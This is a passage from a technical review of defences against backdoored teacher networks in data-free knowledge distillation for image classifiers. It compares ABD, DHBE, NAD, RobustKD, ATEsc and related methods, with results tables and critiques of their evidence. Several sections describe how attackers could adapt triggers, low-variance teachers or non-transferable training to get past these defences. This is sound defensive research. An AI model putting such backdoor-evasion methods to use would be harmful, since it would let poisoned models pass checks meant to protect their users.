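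The paper also says that CMI lost the least accuracy in exchange for a lower ASR, but its figures don't support this. With CMI, ABD lowered accuracy by 9.3 points for the Trojan watermark and 5.1 for BadNets (sq). With ZSKT, it lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for the Trojan watermark and 3.6 for BadNets (grid). CMI's students had higher final accuracy because their baseline accuracy, without ABD, was higher.

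The paper's largest drop in accuracy is in the OOD result for the Trojan watermark. The student lost 20 points and misclassified nearly four clean images in ten, yet the trigger still worked on 21.8% of images. ABD has less control here because it can reduce the patches' weight but can't change them. A likely explanation is that many patches resemble the noisy watermark, so shuffling flags a large share of them. Reducing their weight would then remove much of what the student could learn about ordinary objects, while leaving them enough influence to pass on part of the backdoor. Hong and colleagues don't report how many patches the method flagged, a figure that would test this explanation.

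With BadNets (grid), ABD lowered the OOD student's accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the remaining ASR was 14.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ZSKT student. Hong and colleagues describe OOD distillation with ABD as more robust against this trigger than ZSKT with ABD, which is true only of the accuracy lost. They suggest that a small local pattern is less likely to occur in altered real images than in images made by an adversarial generator.

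### What each part contributes

Hong and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effects of the two parts, removing one component at a time for ZSKT on CIFAR-10 with two triggers. They also turned off the check on shuffles to show what happens when the Shuffling Vaccine uses a poor shuffle. Each cell shows clean accuracy and ASR.

| Defence | BadNets (grid) | Trojan WM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 / 87.8 | 82.7 / 93.9 |
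| Shuffling Vaccine alone | 67.2 / 0.3 | 79.0 / 57.0 |
| Self-Retrospection alone | 68.3 / 76.2 | 79.7 / 44.1 |
| Both | 68.3 / 0.7 | 78.2 / 22.5 |

The Shuffling Vaccine provided nearly all the protection against BadNets (grid), and adding Self-Retrospection left the ASR about the same. The curves show the ASR falling almost to zero at the start of training, while clean accuracy rose much as it would have without the defence, so this student probably never learned the backdoor.

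Against the Trojan watermark, neither part was enough alone, and the combination was clearly better than either. Shuffling alone left 61% of the undefended ASR, and Self-Retrospection alone left 47%. If each part removed the same proportion of the backdoor whether or not the other was present, together they would leave about 29%, an ASR of 26.8%. The actual ASR was close to this, at 22.5%, so the two parts seem to complement each other without interfering much. Together they reduced accuracy by 4.5 points, less than the 6.7-point sum of their separate losses.

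The undefended ASR for BadNets (grid) is 87.8% here but 96.9% in the main comparison. Shuffling reduced the ASR to almost nothing, so this difference doesn't affect the conclusion about it. The difference matters more for Self-Retrospection, whose ASR of 76.2% is 11.6 points below the first baseline and 20.7 below the second. Because the two sets of undefended runs differ by 9.1 points, an 11.6-point drop is weak evidence that Self-Retrospection had much effect on this trigger.

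The different baselines also weaken part of Hong and colleagues' explanation for the poor result. They call BadNets (grid) a fairly weak trigger because its ASR without a defence is relatively low. But in the main comparison, it has the highest undefended ASR of all ten triggers, slightly above Trojan 3x3 and three points above the watermark. BadNets (grid) may still be hard for the search to find, but its undefended ASR isn't a reliable sign of that.

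The ablation's figures for both parts together are identical to those in the main comparison, so Hong and colleagues either ran the main comparison without the check for these two triggers or reused its results in the ablation. If they omitted the check, a better shuffle might bring the watermark's ASR below 22.5%. If they reused the results, the student with both parts may have had a better shuffle than the student with shuffling alone, and some of the apparent benefit of Self-Retrospection would come from the check. A fair test would use the same shuffles with and without Self-Retrospection.

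### Running time

Hong and colleagues report a running time "only 1.03 times higher" than that of ordinary ZSKT with BadNets (grid) on CIFAR-10. They most likely mean 3% longer, although the phrase could also mean slightly more than twice as long.

The extra computation for both parts grows in proportion to the size of the teacher and student, so the method shouldn't become disproportionately slow with larger networks. But Hong and colleagues report the time for only one trigger and very small networks, and they don't say whether it includes the search for a shuffle. A restart would add far more time, because a user who finished distilling, found the accuracy too low and began again without shuffling would roughly double the total.

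### How far the evidence reaches

All the reported results with ABD come from small images, with WideResNets as both teacher and student. The largest teacher takes up 2.2 MB. Hong and colleagues reported no result with ABD for the larger ResNets trained on faces, so its performance on larger networks is unknown. In the CMI tests, they used settings that CMI's developers had published for exactly this pair of networks, and left them unchanged because CMI is very sensitive to them. A user with other networks might have to find new settings without labelled images to guide the search.

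Hong and colleagues repeated each defence experiment with three random seeds, but their tables don't show how much the results varied. Small differences, such as the rise from 4.6% to 10.7% with the 40-layer teacher, are therefore hard to interpret. The main comparison also has only one teacher for each attack, so it can't show whether another teacher poisoned in the same way would give a similar result.

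Hong and colleagues state on their poster that ABD is insensitive to the share of poisoned samples in the teacher's training set, which would be reassuring, since an attacker can choose any share. They tested only one teacher at a time. In federated learning, a student may learn from several teachers at once, some of them poisoned, and they left that case to future work.

The most serious gap is that all ten attacks are older than ABD and were not designed to survive it. Because Hong and colleagues have released their code, someone publishing a poisoned teacher could run ABD first and keep changing the trigger or retraining the teacher until the backdoor got through. Trojan 3x3 would be a good starting point, as it already works a third of the time. Research on backdoor defences often omits tests against informed attackers, but ABD's ASRs are still best read as results against attackers who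 made no effort to avoid it.

ABD might also remove backdoors that serve a legitimate purpose. Some developers plant a backdoor in their own model so they can later prove that someone distilled it without permission. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results suggest a thief could remove such a backdoor without the training data, although they didn't test ABD on this kind of backdoor.

No independent group appears to have repeated the main experiments. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* used the released code with CMI, but on a different kind of teacher, for which ABD worked poorly. For ordinary backdoors, it cites the original paper's results instead of checking them. A replication would be fairly easy to start because Hong and colleagues provide both the code and the poisoned CIFAR-10 teachers. It would be most useful if it added several newly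 trained teachers for each attack, including some with no backdoor.

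## Suppressing triggers throughout distillation

ABD filters the student's inputs for most of training and repairs the student at the end. Another approach trains the student against possible triggers at every step, so that the student learns to copy the teacher's ordinary behaviour while ignoring small changes to an image. Yan and colleagues built one such defence, Data-free Holistic Backdoor Erasing (DHBE), for someone who has good reason to think a model contains a backdoor but has no clean images to repair it with.

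### Two generators and one student

DHBE trains three networks together: a sample generator, a trigger generator and the student. The sample generator, like ZSKT's, makes images on which the teacher and student give different outputs. The trigger generator turns noise into small colour patches, 5 by 5 pixels in the main tests, and DHBE adds each patch to a generated image at a random position. The student learns to match the teacher on the images without patches, and to give the same output whether or not a patch is present.

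For a generated image x and a patch p, the student's loss is

$$\|T(x)-S(x)\|_1+\lambda\,\|S(x)-S(x+p)\|_1.$$

T and S are logits, not probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences across classes. The weight λ is 0.1 in all experiments.

Suppose the teacher gives an image logits of 6, 2 and 1 for three classes, and the student gives 5, 2 and 1.5. The first term of the loss is 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5. If adding a patch changes the student's logits to 2, 2 and 6.5, they move by 3 + 0 + 5 = 8, and the loss is 1.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 2.3. If the patch didn't change the student's logits, the loss would be 1.5.

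In each round, the student takes three training steps to reduce this loss. The sample generator then takes one step to increase the first term, and the trigger generator takes one step to increase the second. Whenever the student learns to ignore one patch, the trigger generator can find another that still works. Self-Retrospection, by contrast, searches for a single pattern per batch, and only late in training. The full run of 15,000 rounds took about six hours on one graphics card.

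The two terms can conflict. If the sample generator produces an image that contains the trigger, the first term trains the student to copy the backdoor, with ten times the weight of the second term. In a simplified version, let a be the share of generated images that contain the trigger and b the share of patches that match it, and suppose the trigger always moves the output by the same amount g. A student that learns the backdoor has a loss of 0.1 × b × g, and one that ignores the trigger has a loss of a × g. Ignoring the trigger therefore gives a lower loss only if the trigger generator produces it more than ten times as often as the sample generator does. That is plausible for small triggers, because the trigger generator makes only small patches. But a student that ignores the trigger also disagrees with the teacher on triggered images, which rewards the sample generator for making more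 of them, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee a clean student.

The experiments suggest that the balance usually works well. When Yan and colleagues distilled from poisoned teachers using only the sample generator, the ASR averaged about 50% across many triggers and reached 98% for some. With the full method, it was close to zero. Results were also stable for any λ between 0.01 and 0.2, which is useful because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune λ.

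Even with λ set to zero, the ASR of a 3×3 BadNets trigger fell from 100% to 8.9%, so part of the effect doesn't come from the loss. Yan and colleagues explain that the patched images still passed through the student during training and changed its batch-normalisation statistics, which weakened its response to the trigger.

λ is the only weight in the published formula, but the example command that Yan and colleagues supply with their code also sets a weight of 0.0001 for total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ.

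### How far a trigger moves an image

DHBE assumes that a trigger changes an image much less than it would take to turn a picture of one class into a picture of another. If that is true, a student can ignore small changes and still tell the classes apart. Yan and colleagues express this with the earth mover's distance W, the smallest average amount of pixel change that turns one collection of images into another:

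$$W(\text{source},\ \text{source with trigger})\ll W(\text{source},\ \text{target}).$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1, two CIFAR-10 images can differ by at most 3,072, the number of colour values in each. Yan and colleagues estimate that the classes are about 870 apart on average and that the closest pair, cat and dog, are about 283 apart. A square trigger can change each of a pixel's three colour values by at most 1, so it can change an image by at most three times its area in pixels. For a 5×5 square that limit is 75, about a quarter of the distance between cat and dog.

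A 10×10 square has a limit of 300, which is more than the distance from cat to dog. Yan and colleagues argue that people would easily notice such a large patch, but this is only true if someone looks at the inputs, and there may be no one looking when a camera sends its pictures straight to a classifier.

They also give limits for triggers that cover the whole picture. For a CIFAR-10 image, using an illustrative strength of 0.1 for the sinusoidal signal and the watermark, their formulas give:

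| Trigger | Calculation | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the two lowest bits of every colour value | 3/255 × 3,072 | 36 |
| 5×5 square | 5 × 5 × 3 | 75 |
| Sinusoidal signal, amplitude 0.1 | 0.1/√2 × 3,072 | 217 |
| 10×10 square | 10 × 10 × 3 | 300 |
| Watermark at 10% opacity | 0.1 × 3,072 | 307 |

The upper limit on the watermark's effect is larger than the distance from cat to dog, but the actual effect is usually smaller, because the watermark changes a colour value by the full 0.1 only where the mark is white and the picture is black, or the reverse. So the premise probably holds for many faint full-image triggers, though by a smaller margin than for small squares.

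DHBE could miss these triggers even where the premise holds. Altering the lowest two bits changes an image less in total than a 5×5 square can, but it spreads the change over all 1,024 pixels. A generator that makes only 5×5 patches can't produce such a pattern, so the student never learns to ignore it. The appendix lists a design for a trigger generator that covers the whole image, but Yan and colleagues report no ASR for any full-image trigger. Their results don't show how DHBE would do against Blend, Sig or the Trojan watermark, all of which Hong and colleagues tested ABD against.

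The premise is also weaker when classes look alike, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge for face recognition. They tested this with 100 people from VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs, and ran the same settings on two other datasets:

| Dataset and BadNets trigger | Clean accuracy before → after | ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, 3×3 | 96.9% → 96.3% | 100% → 6.5% |
| VGGFace2, 5×5 | 96.8% → 95.8% | 100% → 0.0% |
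| CIFAR-100, 3×3 | 77.3% → 76.1% | 100% → 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 5×5 | 77.3% → 75.2% | 99.8% → 2.6% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 3×3 | 68.6% → 66.6% | 98.6% → 1.2% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5×5 | 68.5% → 64.3% | 99.2% → 2.6% |

The face classifiers lost less than one point of accuracy, while the Mini-ImageNet classifiers, whose classes are much more varied, lost up to 4.2 points. Similar-looking classes evidently don't make the method fail. But Yan and colleagues didn't measure the distance between the faces of different people, so it isn't clear that this dataset violates the premise. Its images are also 64 pixels wide, so a 5×5 patch covers 0.6% of the picture, compared with 2.4% in CIFAR-10. A harder test would use classes that differ only in a detail roughly the size of the patch, such as two bird species with different markings around the eye.

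### Nine backdoors on CIFAR-10

For their main comparison, Yan and colleagues used three attacks (BadNets, clean-label and Trojaning), each with square triggers 2, 3 and 5 pixels wide. In their version of Trojaning, the attacker designs a trigger that strongly activates ten chosen neurons, then retrains only the final layer to connect those neurons to the target class. All nine poisoned models were ResNet-18s.

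One of the rival methods was neural attention distillation (NAD), which uses "teacher" and "student" differently from ABD. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) first fine-tune a copy of the poisoned model on a few clean, labelled images. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original becomes the student. The student then trains on the same images to give correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which record how strongly a layer responds at each place in the image. To make a map, the method squares each channel's activation at each location and sums across channels. If the poisoned model responds strongly where a trigger would be, matching the teacher's maps should weaken that response.

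The other rivals were ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, fine-pruning, mode connectivity repair and generative distribution modelling. Mode connectivity repair trains a continuous path of networks between two copies of the poisoned model and keeps one from the middle. Generative distribution modelling learns a whole range of patches that activate the backdoor and then trains the model to ignore them. Averaged over the nine backdoors, the results were:

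| Method | Clean images needed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 94.95% | 87.31% |
| Fine-tuning | 2,000 | 90.57% | 14.31% |
| Fine-pruning | 2,000 | 91.85% | 30.63% |
| Neural attention distillation | 2,000 | 90.62% | 3.60% |
| Mode connectivity repair | 2,000 | 90.20% | 2.72% |
| Generative distribution modelling | 1,000, plus the target class | 94.19% | 0.27% |
| DHBE | None | 94.27% | 1.59% |

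DHBE's clearest advantage is accuracy, which it lowered by 0.7 points, while the four methods that used 2,000 images lowered it by 3.1 to 4.8. Its ASR was only slightly lower than NAD's overall, and NAD's was lower for all three Trojaning triggers. A single failure raised fine-tuning's mean ASR. A 5×5 clean-label trigger still worked 96.4% of the time, and without it the mean would be 4.0%.

Generative distribution modelling achieved the lowest attack success rate and nearly matched DHBE's accuracy. However, Yan and colleagues gave it the correct target class, which a real defender would first have to identify.

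NAD looks better in its original tests. Li and colleagues used 5% of the clean training data against six attacks and reduced the mean ASR from 99.0% to 7.2%, while accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Yan and colleagues argue that accuracy fell by only 2.7 points because the models were poorly trained, and that a model starting at 95% could lose more. However, three of the six attacks used full-image triggers, for which DHBE has no results. NAD reduced the ASR to 4.0% for Blend, 2.5% for the sinusoidal signal and 3.2% for a trigger that imitates a reflection in glass. Li and colleagues chose the strength of the attention loss separately for each attack, which would be difficult for a defender who doesn't know the attack. Even so, a defender with a couple of thousand clean images and no idea what the trigger looks like has some reason to prefer NAD.

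Repair methods have also come to need less clean data since then. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* reports effective repair with only 0.1% of the clean data, which would be 50 images for CIFAR-10.

### Repeated and oversized triggers

Yan and colleagues also checked whether the repaired models still responded weakly to the trigger. They added the same trigger to an image four or nine times, in case several weak responses added up to a strong one. They used the BadNets triggers in all three sizes:

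| Method | One copy | Four copies | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.2% | 31.1% | 60.5% |
| Neural attention distillation | 3.6% | 40.1% | 62.2% |
| Generative distribution modelling | 0.4% | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| DHBE | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

NAD's ASR rose from 7.1% with one copy of the 3×3 trigger to 84.3% with four and 100% with nine. An attacker could add copies without retraining the model or designing a new trigger, so this takes less effort than the attacks on repaired models described earlier. The extra copies barely affected DHBE's students, whose last convolutional layer also had the smallest measured response to the trigger. The same test would add useful evidence on ABD.

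A defender also has to choose the size of the generated patches without knowing the size of the trigger. When Yan and colleagues varied both, a generator that made 7×7 patches removed triggers of every size they tried and lowered accuracy by about one point. Choosing a slightly large patch therefore seems safer than guessing the exact size.

### Repairing a model or compressing it

DHBE lost less than a point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ABD lost an average of six points with ZSKT. This doesn't make DHBE the better defence, because the two methods' students start differently. DHBE's student begins as a copy of the teacher, including its accuracy and its backdoor, so DHBE only has to remove the backdoor without damaging the accuracy. ABD's students were narrower than their teachers, so they couldn't start as copies and had to learn the whole task from surrogate data.

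The ASR figures aren't directly comparable either. Yan and colleagues count only images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger, so their figures exclude the accidental errors that ABD's include.

Many defences that use distillation are repairs in this sense. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) calls their aim "knowledge filtering", meaning the student should receive only what it needs for the ordinary task. *BeDKD* (2025) also starts the student as a copy of the poisoned model, then alternates between copying the teacher's normal behaviour and suppressing the backdoor, using small amounts of clean and poisoned data.

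Yan and colleagues start from the teacher's weights to speed up training, so DHBE could presumably train a smaller student from scratch, but they don't report testing this. A user could also repair the teacher with DHBE, then distil it normally. This looks promising for small patch triggers, since the repaired model keeps nearly all its accuracy and hardly responds to the trigger. It still needs testing, because a repaired teacher might produce a poor student or retain a weak backdoor that distillation passes on.

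In *Clean and Compact*, Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) repair and compress a poisoned model without any original data. They split each layer's weights into simple components and weaken unusually strong ones, because they found that triggers rely on these. They then discard the weakest components to make the model smaller. Finally, they distil from the poisoned model on 5,120 synthetic images. The loss rewards the student for matching the poisoned model on those images and for disagreeing with it on versions altered to cause misclassification, often into the attacker's target class.

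This reduced a ResNet-18 from 11.2 million parameters to 2.8 million. Across four attacks with a single target class, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.3 points and the ASR ended between 0.6% and 2.5%. The attacks included WaNet's warping and a blended image, which DHBE's tests didn't cover.

Most of the protection came from weakening the strong components rather than from distillation. In tests without compression, weakening these components left ASRs between 1.5% and 14.3%, whereas distillation alone left ASRs between 78.9% and 99.9%. This doesn't contradict DHBE's results, since Phan and colleagues distilled for only five epochs and updated only the batch-normalisation layers. These results suggest that a student that starts with a backdoor may need much longer or more extensive retraining to lose it.

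### Reducing the variance of the teacher's features

*Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustKD, a method intended to compress a teacher and suppress its backdoor in the same process. It applies to feature distillation, in which the student copies the values, or features, in the teacher's inner layers. RobustKD alters these features before the student copies them.

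The method relies on a difference in variance, the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues found that the features of models poisoned by three attacks had a variance at least 30% higher than a normal model's. They suggest that a poisoned model concentrates on the region where the trigger appears, while a clean model spreads its attention more evenly.

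A few strong features can greatly increase variance. The values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 have a variance of 4, and reducing the 6 to 2 lowers it to 0.16. If the 6 came from a channel that serves the backdoor, the reduction would remove most of that channel's influence. But a channel that responds strongly to a useful feature, such as a wheel, would raise the variance in the same way. Making every feature equal would reduce the variance to zero but leave the student nothing to learn.

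RobustKD therefore adds a second requirement, that the altered features still lead to the correct label. If F is the teacher's original set of features, the altered features are F′ = F + m·p, where p is an adjustable mask of the same size and m sets its strength. The method minimises

$$-\sum_i y_i\log B(F')_i+\operatorname{Var}(F'),$$

where B(F′) is the output of the teacher's final layer and y is the correct label. The mask starts from the average features of several clean images. The student then copies F′ instead of F.

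The label term requires clean, labelled images, so ABD's user can't use the method. Chen and colleagues don't specify how many images the defender needs. They acknowledge that RobustKD works less well when the student copies only the teacher's output probabilities, which is how ABD's students mainly learn.

Chen and colleagues tested two attacks that pass readily through feature distillation. CKD uses the trigger to push selected neurons towards a fixed value. The latent backdoor attack links the trigger to features in the teacher's middle layers. Averaged over twelve combinations of dataset, teacher and student, the results were:

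| Attack | ASR, ordinary → RobustKD | Clean accuracy, ordinary → RobustKD |
|---|---|---|
| CKD | 84.6% → 6.8% | 89.8% → 87.0% |
| Latent backdoor | 71.3% → 4.7% | 89.5% → 87.3% |

The twelve combinations included traffic signs, flowers and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so these tests covered larger and more varied images than ABD's. They also involved real compression, with one student having 0.70 million parameters to its teacher's 5.87 million. RobustKD did worse when the student closely resembled the teacher. A student with the same width as its teacher but fewer layers had an ASR of 13.3% against CKD.

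The variance term may contribute less to the defence than the method's name suggests. When Chen and colleagues used only the label term to adjust the features, the defence still worked well, and in the best case the student kept only 2% of the backdoor. Using only the variance term removed more of the backdoor but usually lowered accuracy by about six points. Much of the protection may therefore come from having clean, labelled images. Comparing RobustKD with other defences given the same images would help settle this, but the main results compare it only with undefended feature distillation.

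Another problem is that the published algorithm chooses the mask strength m by searching for the highest accuracy and the lowest ASR, but a defender can't measure the ASR without the trigger. Using a fixed value would avoid this. Chen and colleagues used 0.2 in their main experiments and found that the defence removed at least 70% of the backdoor across the range they tried, with the best results at 0.1.

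An attacker who knows about RobustKD can train a teacher whose features have low variance. Chen and colleagues tried this by adding a variance penalty to CKD, and tested the resulting teacher with four students on CIFAR-100. With RobustKD, the ASR was 12.9% to 19.4%, compared with 3.3% to 13.3% for ordinary CKD on the same student designs. The ASR more than tripled for the two students that had been hardest to attack. The penalty also lowered the poisoned teacher's accuracy by a few points, to 75.5%.

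RobustKD still seems to have blocked most of this attack, but how much it contributed is uncertain because Chen and colleagues don't report how often the low-variance backdoor passes to an undefended student. If the penalty also made the backdoor harder to transfer, a weaker attack would explain some of the low ASR. The attacker also tried only one change to the training objective and, as with ABD, could keep adjusting the teacher against the published defence.

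## Filtering by adversarial robustness, and the teachers that defeated ABD

An attacker who controls a teacher's training can add triggers and false labels to the data, and can also change the training objective so that the network processes triggered images as differently as possible from clean ones. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* reports that ABD failed to stop either of the two backdoors tested in teachers of this kind. The paper, led by Ziming Hong (not the Hong who led the work on ABD), also introduces a replacement called Adversarial Trap Escaping (ATEsc), which sorts synthetic images by how easily a small change to the pixels alters the teacher's prediction.

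### Teachers trained to fail on some inputs

*Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the technique to help developers prove that they own a model and stop it from working on data they haven't authorised. The method trains a network to perform normally on one kind of input (the "permitted" domain) and badly on another (the "blocked" domain).

In the version that Ziming Hong's team used for backdoors, the teacher minimises

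$$L_{\text{id}}-\min(1,\ \alpha\,L_{\text{out}}\,L_{\text{feat}})+\lambda_{\text{cls}}L_{\text{cls}}.$$

L_id penalises wrong answers on permitted images. L_out is the KL divergence between the teacher's outputs on blocked and permitted images, and L_feat measures how far apart the two sets of images lie in the teacher's inner features. Because of the minus sign, training increases both differences until α times their product reaches 1, after which increasing them further no longer lowers the loss. L_cls trains the teacher to assign all blocked images to one chosen class. α and λ_cls are weights.

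To plant a backdoor, the attacker uses clean images as the permitted domain, the same images with a trigger as the blocked domain, and the target class as the chosen class. The middle term moves the features of triggered images far from those of clean images. Without it, the method is close to ordinary backdoor training, which only requires the teacher to give triggered images the wrong label.

The training data differs too. Half of every batch comes from the blocked domain, whereas Hong and colleagues put a trigger in only 10% of the samples when they trained their poisoned teachers for ABD.

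The resulting CIFAR-10 teachers classified 90.2% to 90.7% of clean images correctly, and their triggers worked at least 98.3% of the time. Someone with clean data might try to remove the planted behaviour by fine-tuning, but ABD's user has no such data. *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (2024) notes that in early tests non-transferable models resisted removal attacks that used up to 30% of the permitted data, but *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025) described their robustness to later changes as poorly evaluated.

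### Why the generator drifts towards the blocked domain

CMI and similar methods train their generators to match the means and variances stored in the teacher's batch-normalisation layers. In a non-transferable teacher, those statistics come from a mixture of both domains. Suppose a channel averages 1 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones. If half of each training batch contained the trigger, the stored mean would be 3, and a generator that made only clean-looking images would produce a mean 2 too low. If a tenth of the batch contained the trigger, the stored mean would be 1.4, and the generator's mean would be only 0.4 too low. An ordinary poisoned teacher may therefore also push the generator towards images with trigger features, but less strongly.

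The disagreement objective adds to this pull. As with ordinary poisoned teachers, it rewards images that bring out the planted behaviour, and here the teacher was deliberately trained to give very different outputs on such images. The student then has to learn two conflicting tasks from images that often mix features of both domains. As a result, it picks up the planted behaviour and does worse on the ordinary task, which Ziming Hong's team call the "OOD trap".

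They tested the role of the stored statistics with teachers trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, using images of digits as the blocked domain. With CMI, the student assigned 76.1% of digits to the teacher's chosen class. Removing the term that matches the statistics reduced this to 14.7%. With NAYER, a newer generator-based method, the same change reduced it from 97.9% to 8.0%. The statistics therefore seem to cause most of the transfer in this case, though the test didn't include triggers.

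Removing the term isn't a good defence, because it usually makes the synthetic images worse. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of NAYER's student dropped from 49.4% to 39.1%, while that of CMI's student stayed poor (34.0% before, 36.0% after). ZSKT never uses the stored statistics, and its students could still do no better than random guessing.

A toy experiment helps explain this last failure. Ziming Hong's team trained small networks without batch normalisation to sort points on a plane into three classes, then distilled them using disagreement alone. The student of a full non-transferable teacher scored 34.8% on the permitted domain, about chance. When the team removed the output-difference term, the feature-difference term or both from the teacher's objective, the student scored above 99%. Every student still learned the planted behaviour. The two terms therefore weren't needed to pass that behaviour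 on, but together they could stop the student from learning the permitted task.

This damage can be useful to a developer, because someone who copies a non-transferable model without its training data may get a student that hardly works. ATEsc could weaken that protection.

### ABD on non-transferable teachers

Ziming Hong's team tested ABD with CMI, following its released code, and distilled ResNet-34 teachers into ResNet-18 students. They used two triggers that cover the whole picture, a faintly blended image and the sinusoidal signal. Each cell gives clean accuracy and ASR in percent.

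| Defence | Blended | Sinusoidal signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 / 99.9 | 46.0 / 100 |
| Shuffling Vaccine | 37.5 / 99.8 | 34.8 / 100 |
| Shuffling Vaccine and Self-Retrospection | 16.4 / 98.1 | 37.8 / 100 |
| ATEsc | 59.7 / 19.0 | 46.9 / 32.2 |

With ordinary poisoned teachers, ABD had reduced the ASR of CMI's students to 8% or less. Here it barely changed the ASR and lowered accuracy. The complete defence also did badly when the blocked domain had nothing to do with triggers, lowering accuracy from 34.0% to 12.1% with digits and from 37.7% to 12.5% with photographs from another dataset, STL-10.

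*When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* attributes these results to the OOD trap without examining which part of ABD fails. The most likely weakness is the Shuffling Vaccine's assumption that a backdoor depends on a few channels. A non-transferable teacher learns to separate triggered images from clean ones across all its features, so the trigger may affect many channels. Shuffling could then disrupt the teacher's predictions on both kinds of image, and the suspicion score would no longer distinguish them. Measuring these teachers' suspicion scores on clean and triggered images would test this explanation.

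The Shuffling Vaccine could also fail even with a good score. The batch-statistics term works against its penalty on suspicious images by rewarding images that resemble the triggered half of the training data. ABD's check on shuffles might also fail, because it can reject a good shuffle when a large share of the images are suspicious.

Self-Retrospection has a related problem. Its search gets little information from images that already contain traces of the trigger, and CMI may produce many such images here.

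The Blended student with both parts of ABD probably also assigned most images to the target class, with or without the trigger, since its accuracy was 16.4% and its ASR was 98.1%. Self-Retrospection's objective allows this constant answer unless the distillation loss prevents it. The other student didn't collapse in this way, since Self-Retrospection slightly raised its accuracy.

Ziming Hong's team didn't run ABD on a ResNet-34 with an ordinary backdoor as a control, so some of the failure may come from using ABD on a network it wasn't designed around. The undefended students also performed poorly, which gave any defence a bad starting point. But ABD still doesn't look effective here, because the triggers worked almost every time.

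### Sorting images by how easily their labels change

ATEsc tests each synthetic image by altering the image instead of the teacher. Let ỹ be the class that the teacher T assigns to image x. ATEsc uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard way to find small changes that cause errors, and repeats the step

$$\hat{x}\leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\hat{x}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_{\hat{x}}\,L(T(\hat{x}),\tilde{y})\big),$$

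starting from x. L is the cross-entropy loss, so each step of size η makes ỹ less likely. The operation Π keeps the total change within a limit ε. If the teacher's class changes, ATEsc puts the original image in a "fragile" group and treats it as ordinary. If the class stays the same, the image goes into a "robust" group of suspects.

A teacher has to draw complicated boundaries between classes of clean images, such as cats and dogs, so a small change can push an image across one. Triggered images all belong to one class, and a non-transferable teacher places them far from the other images, so a small change usually doesn't alter their predicted class. Tests on real images from both domains found this difference in robustness across several networks and datasets.

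The student S then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{fragile}}\big[D_{KL}(S(x)\,\|\,T(x))\big]-\min\Big(1,\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{robust}}\big[D_{KL}(S(x)\,\|\,T(x))\big]\Big).$$

The first term is ordinary distillation, applied only to fragile images. The second, a forgetting term, rewards the student for disagreeing with the teacher on robust images, up to a limit. Suppose the teacher gives a robust image probabilities of 0.01 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0.98 for truck. A student that gives the same probabilities has a divergence of zero and gets no reward from the second term. A student that gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has a divergence of about 4.0 and a lower loss. The second term doesn't specify a correct answer, so this student's loss falls even if the image looks like a dog.

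Both ABD and ATEsc treat a prediction that survives interference as a possible sign of a backdoor. With ZSKT and CMI, ABD's Shuffling Vaccine changes which images the generator makes. ATEsc instead keeps the generator's objective the same and changes what the student learns from the images.

PGD's extra gradient steps take time, but a single-step attack may be enough. When Ziming Hong's team used one instead on teachers without triggers, the results were generally similar. The perturbation limit ε matters more. If it is too small, ordinary images also keep their class and are flagged as suspicious, and if it is too large, nearly every image changes class and the filter removes nothing. In tests with digits as the blocked domain, a larger ε generally gave better protection within the range they tried. A user with no labels and no trigger would have little basis for choosing ε.

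### What filtering leaves behind

The backdoor tests used four triggers and three distillation methods: CMI, NAYER and the older DFQ, which extends ZSKT. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in percent, with the standard deviation of the ASR for ATEsc's two versions.

| Method and trigger | No defence | Filtering alone | Filtering and forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFQ, BadNets (sq) | 67.6 / 71.3 | 70.9 / 96.6 ± 4.0 | 66.6 / 2.9 ± 3.6 |
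| DFQ, BadNets (grid) | 72.3 / 100 | 75.2 / 100 ± 0.0 | 62.1 / 11.4 ± 9.1 |
| DFQ, Blended | 52.1 / 99.9 | 52.2 / 99.9 ± 0.1 | 57.0 / 43.1 ± 46.6 |
| DFQ, Sig | 62.5 / 99.9 | 68.2 / 100 ± 0.0 | 65.8 / 65.5 ± 29.5 |
| CMI, BadNets (sq) | 10.0 / 100 | 76.3 / 96.5 ± 0.6 | 68.5 / 3.6 ± 3.5 |
| CMI, BadNets (grid) | 10.0 / 100 | 74.1 / 100 ± 0.0 | 62.8 / 2.2 ± 1.9 |
| CMI, Blended | 50.5 / 99.9 | 68.3 / 48.0 ± 39.3 | 59.7 / 19.0 ± 5.5 |
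| CMI, Sig | 46.0 / 100 | 67.1 / 100 ± 0.0 | 46.9 / 32.2 ± 15.1 |
| NAYER, BadNets (sq) | 10.0 / 100 | 80.8 / 97.5 ± 0.4 | 68.9 / 34.6 ± 47.3 |
| NAYER, BadNets (grid) | 10.0 / 100 | 74.3 / 100 ± 0.0 | 77.8 / 68.5 ± 47.1 |
| NAYER, Blended | 70.6 / 100 | 79.0 / 99.2 ± 0.9 | 67.0 / 10.2 ± 6.3 |
| NAYER, Sig | 65.8 / 100 | 70.1 / 100 ± 0.0 | 55.8 / 56.2 ± 17.6 |

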